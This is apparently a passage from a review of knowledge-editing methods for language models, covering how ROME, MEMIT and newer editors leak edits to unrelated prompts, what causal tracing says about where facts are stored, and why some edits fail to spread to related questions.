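The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, so some of the drop comes from the added sentence rather than the edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the cause is recency bias, a tendency to repeat what has just appeared in the text. The edited models should therefore be compared with the unedited one on the same prompts. On CounterFact, all three methods are within 0.04 of the unedited GPT-J. On CounterFact+, FT-L is 0.09 below it, MEMIT 0.23 and ROME 0.30. The added sentence also increases the unedited model's average margin in favour of the right answer but makes the margins of ROME and MEMIT negative. The unedited model's margin may increase because the sentence makes clear what kind of answer should follow.

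A harder objection is that CounterFact+ states the false fact, including the wrong answer, just before the question, rather than only mentioning the edited subject. An edited model might be unusually likely to repeat a statement that matches its edit, which would be a narrower fault than the one in the Obama example.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, provide some evidence against the narrower reading. One of their tests uses prompts about an unrelated property of the edited subject, without stating the edit. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, such a prompt might be "The color of Eiffel Tower is". On GPT-J, the share of prompts on which the true answer was more probable than the edited object fell from 79.7 per cent before editing to 11.9 per cent after ROME. The edited object had an average probability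 of 48.4 per cent, and the true answer 3.3 per cent. So naming the subject is enough to cause serious errors, though the test differs from the Obama example, where the prompt mentions the Louvre but is about someone else.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the CounterFact+ procedure on 1,683 facts with larger models. The figures are the percentage of prompts on which the model ranked the original answer above the edited object.

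| Model | Parameters | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 62.0 | 30.4 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.3 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 58.3 | 8.8 | 16.2 |

The GPT-J results closely match those from 2023. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had found that ROME's score on CounterFact+ rose with model size, from 0.11 on GPT-2 medium to 0.33 on GPT-J, but they could not tell whether the problem would disappear in very large models. The results for the other two models help to answer that question, since the problem was worst in the 20-billion-parameter model. ROME did much less damage to Llama 3 than to the other two models, but this was not true of MEMIT, so the damage depends on the combination of model and method as well as on size. All three models are small by current standards.

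The 2023 paper did not test several edits in the same model, although MEMIT was designed for that. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested a long series of edits to GPT-J, made one after another. The Neighborhood Score fell steadily with both ROME and MEMIT, though the model took longer to break down with MEMIT. This was the ordinary score, without the edit in front of the prompts. It misses much of the damage from one edit, but it can evidently still detect damage once enough edits accumulate.

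FT-L leads on CounterFact+, but this does not make it the better editor, because it generalises poorly. In the ROME paper, models edited with FT-L gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on fewer than half of the rephrased questions. A method that changes less naturally does less damage, and one that changed nothing would have perfect specificity. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and use FT-L only as a baseline. Their case against ROME and MEMIT rests on comparing them with the unedited model, so FT-L's poor generalisation does not affect it.

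### A closer look at the old score

In January 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the second fault directly in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in a single batch, and repeated this with values of λ, the setting that protects existing facts, ranging from 150 to 1.5 million. A useful measure of specificity should change a good deal over that range.

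The two-answer comparison, which works like the Neighborhood Score, stayed between 87.1 and 89.7 per cent. The unedited model scored 89.3, so the setting with the strongest protection appeared to improve on it. KL divergence ranged from 0.015 with the strongest protection to 0.552 with the weakest. At the weakest setting, the model's most likely next token changed on about a quarter of the prompts, but the two-answer score was only about two points below the unedited model's.

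The contrast was smaller on the other two models. Over the same range of λ, the old score fell from 77.8 to 68.4 on GPT-2 XL and from 85.5 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5. It also ranked the settings in nearly the right order on all three models. The old score is therefore coarse but informative. KL divergence also has a weakness, because it counts harmless changes of wording along with factual errors.

Liu and colleagues also found a reason why the old score is so easy to pass. Before any editing, they asked Llama 3 the test questions and had another model judge its answers, about half of which agreed with the dataset. On the remaining questions, Llama 3 still passed the two-answer comparison 81.2 per cent of the time, because it only had to give the listed answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. CounterFact+ has the same problem wherever it uses the Neighborhood Score.

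These results support the 2023 paper's case for measuring the whole distribution. They are not evidence for or against its other remedy, because Liu and colleagues did not put the edits in front of their prompts.

The choice of metric also affects which methods look safe. AlphaEdit, a newer method, drops MEMIT's λ penalty and only makes changes in directions that should leave other facts unchanged. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 87.2 on the old test and MEMIT scored 87.7, so they looked about equally safe. But AlphaEdit's KL divergence was 0.63 and MEMIT's was 0.43, which means AlphaEdit disturbed the model's other predictions nearly 50% more. Slightly fewer of its edits also succeeded.

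## Why edits leak, and what that says about where facts are stored

ROME changes a single MLP layer because Meng and colleagues believed they had found where GPT models recall facts. If they were right, one might expect an edit there to change the intended fact and little else. In practice, ROME's edits change much more than that, which raises doubts about whether the facts are stored there. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues draw no conclusion about storage from their results. The location could still be right if the new value that ROME writes there disturbs later parts of the model.

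### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the program saves the activations inside the model. In the second, it adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong. The third run repeats the noisy one, except that the program restores the saved activation at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation probably carried the information the model needed:

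indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found an average drop of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from MLP layers, which peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. To measure MLP and attention separately, Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers at once, so the method can identify a region but not a precise layer.

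They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this idea with ROME by making edits at many layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best in the middle layers. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

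But the same paper conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold the fact, and the original may have been stored elsewhere.

### How attention spreads an edit

To find the source of the leak in GPT-J, Wang and colleagues copied activations from a model edited with ROME into the unedited model. Each prompt began with the edited statement, as in CounterFact+. Copying the MLP outputs of six layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.59 per cent, and copying attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74 per cent, compared with 5.26 per cent for the whole edit. The MLP result was expected, since ROME edits an MLP layer. The attention result was more informative because it came from middle and upper layers that ROME had not edited.

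An attention layer contains many heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. After an edit, some heads at the end of the prompt gave much more weight to the edited subject, which Wang and colleagues call attention drift. The further the most affected heads drifted, the more probable the edited object tended to become. The correlation was 0.55 on prompts that began with the edit and 0.53 on prompts about unrelated attributes of the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's colour.

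To test whether the drift caused the errors, the researchers put the unedited model's saved attention weights into the edited model across ten consecutive layers, leaving the edit itself in place. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0 per cent on one kind of prompt and by 89.6 per cent on the other. The probability of the right answer rose by 28.6 per cent on one and more than eightfold on the other.

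Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to ROME's search for the new value v:

L(v) = L_ROME(v) + γ Σ_h KL(A_h ‖ A\*_h(v))

A_h is the set of weights that head h, at the end of the prompt, gives to earlier tokens in the unedited model. A\*_h(v) is the same set with the new value v in place, and γ controls the strength of the penalty. The sum covers only heads that now give the subject more weight than any head in the same layer did before the edit. Restricting every head worked less well.

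The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the model ranked the right answer above the edited object.

| Model | Test | Unedited | ROME | ROME with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Edit in front | 61.99 | 30.42 | 49.35 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Unrelated attribute | 79.73 | 11.94 | 27.75 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Edit in front | 64.25 | 52.21 | 58.51 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Unrelated attribute | 92.66 | 29.38 | 47.67 |
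| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | Edit in front | 58.34 | 8.84 | 34.95 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | Unrelated attribute | 83.76 | 15.11 | 34.89 |

SADR helps in every row, but it lowers scores on rephrased questions about the edited fact by about three points. Even so, all three models still do much worse on unrelated attributes than they did before the edit. SADR also does little for MEMIT on GPT-NeoX, where the score with the edit stated first in the prompt rises only from 16.22 to 18.49.

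When tested on unrelated attributes, ROME does worst on GPT-J, the smallest of the three models, rather than on GPT-NeoX. This is further evidence that model size alone does not determine how much damage an edit does.

SADR reduces the leak even though it leaves the edit in the same layer, so at least part of the damage must come from the value ROME writes and the way later attention heads respond to it. Poor specificity is therefore weak evidence that facts are stored somewhere other than where ROME edits.

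### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Hase and colleagues tested the localization claim more directly, one fact at a time. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many facts, the strongest effects were outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effect for that fact.

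Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Those figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average success score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on several other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and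 other measures of success.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has gathered in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. The two papers differ mainly over what a successful edit proves. Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts and found that the middle layers are a good place to edit. Hase and colleagues accept this and credit tracing with revealing the importance of the last subject token, but tracing failed to pick the best layer for a particular fact.

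Meng and his co-author David Bau discussed the methods and conclusions with Hase's team, who thank them in the paper. Meng and Bau do not appear to have published a reply.

Later work mostly fits this division between averages and single facts. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, as it did in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Edits also worked best in roughly that region, but the best layers did not exactly match the tracing results, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them.

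*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but a method that edits one layer would have no obvious way to choose among those layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more regular difference for rules. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances of the rule had theirs in layers 13 to 15.

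Some evidence points the other way. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. The study compared a handful of sites, so it supports using tracing to choose a region more than to locate individual facts. Researchers still use tracing to choose regions. For example, *Moir* (2026) describes an editor that works on six neighbouring layers, chosen because their combined tracing effect is the largest.

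### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact was

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, challenged the use of edits as evidence more generally. They studied truthfulness in a seven-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often did nothing. This looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads were special.

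Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these better edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, so the earlier difference had come from the crude edit. Both sets came close to retraining on the whole model's heads. Of 24 single heads they picked at random, five were enough on their own. These results undermine the argument that a place must hold a behaviour because an edit there changes it. They do not directly refute Meng and colleagues' claim about facts and MLP layers, because the experiment concerned truthfulness and attention heads.

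ROME may also leave the old fact in the model. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that after an edit, the original answer was still among GPT-J's ten most likely tokens in 46 per cent of cases. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal without erasing the old one. The result fits an override, though an old answer such as "Paris" might rank highly anyway because it is a plausible guess for a landmark.

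Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, use edits to search for knowledge, which makes their method a useful test of the same issue. They edit a fact in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT and see which transcoder features appear or disappear. They prefer MEMIT to ROME because earlier studies report that models store facts across several layers. They then manipulate the selected features in the unedited model to test whether those features affect the answer.

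Over 24 edits, the features that had appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number ranked only by their influence on that answer. The features that had disappeared lowered the old answer's score by 42.4, compared with 41.3 for ranking by influence alone. When the researchers filtered out features that also moved on control prompts, ranking by influence alone suppressed the old answer more. The edits thus helped to find features that produce the new answer but added little to the search for those behind the old one, as one would expect if an edit mostly overrides a fact.

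### Edits that do not spread far enough

An edit can also change too little. At the 2022 hackathon, Hoelscher-Obermaier's team used ROME to make a model state that Michelle Obama was married to Trump, but the model did not then state that Trump was married to Michelle Obama. Similarly, an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome did not place it in Italy. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the first problem in their paper, saying that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse need two separate edits.

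Both kinds of failure make sense given that ROME's key represents only the subject. Any prompt that names the subject triggers the edit, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the edited fact. A question about Trump's wife doesn't trigger it because the question doesn't name the subject, even though the edited fact supplies the answer.

A good editing method has to change every answer that follows from the new fact and leave other answers alone. It can't do this just by checking for the subject's name or repeating the new object. If an edit moves the Louvre to an Italian city, the museum's country should become Italy, but its architect should stay the same. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) define the task this way in *SAKE* and blame the failures on methods that fit an edit to a single prompt. SAKE instead uses many paraphrases and implications of the new fact. It leaves the weights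 alone and adjusts the model's final activations whenever a prompt is close enough to those examples. A looser distance limit catches more paraphrases but also changes the answers to more unrelated prompts.

He and colleagues studied questions that combine two facts. Suppose an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world. The model should then say that the world's tallest building is in France. To answer without writing out its reasoning, it has to identify the building in earlier layers and find the country in later ones. An edit to the first fact can therefore be in too deep a layer to affect the answer, and an edit to the second can be in too early a layer.

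The researchers put copies of the same edit into several layers of GPT-J. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of two-step questions the model answered correctly, and the last shows the ordinary Neighborhood Score on 100 CounterFact records.

| Layers edited | First fact edited | Second fact edited | Average | Neighborhood Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
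| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

Editing six layers almost doubled the average, but it ruined specificity. The whole gain came from edits to the second fact, where the edited object is also the correct final answer. A model that gives the edited object too readily would do well on these questions, so some of the apparent improvement in reasoning may come from the leak.

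Text before a prompt can also bring the old fact back. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT. They counted an edit as successful only if the model's output included the new answer and left out the old one. The success rate fell from 90.9 per cent without context to 46.4 per cent after a sentence that mentioned the old answer. For example, one edit changed Michael Jordan's sport to soccer, and the prompt about him followed a sentence about basketball.

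Their method, CoRE, fits each edit in several contexts and penalises differences between the resulting activations. It raised the success rate after such sentences to 55.4 per cent. Another editor, EMMET, reached 78.0 per cent, but the model lost most of its general ability. EMMET's specificity was also only 14.7 per cent, compared with 34.7 for MEMIT. CoRE avoided that damage, with a specificity of 34.8 per cent. However, this figure comes from the ordinary CounterFact prompts, which do not mention the edited subject, so it does not show whether CoRE's edits are less "loud" than MEMIT's.

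The evidence on newer editors comes from fairly small open models. Park and colleagues used Llama 3 and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters, and He and colleagues used GPT-J, which dates from 2021. Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on the leading closed models because they do not have access to the weights.
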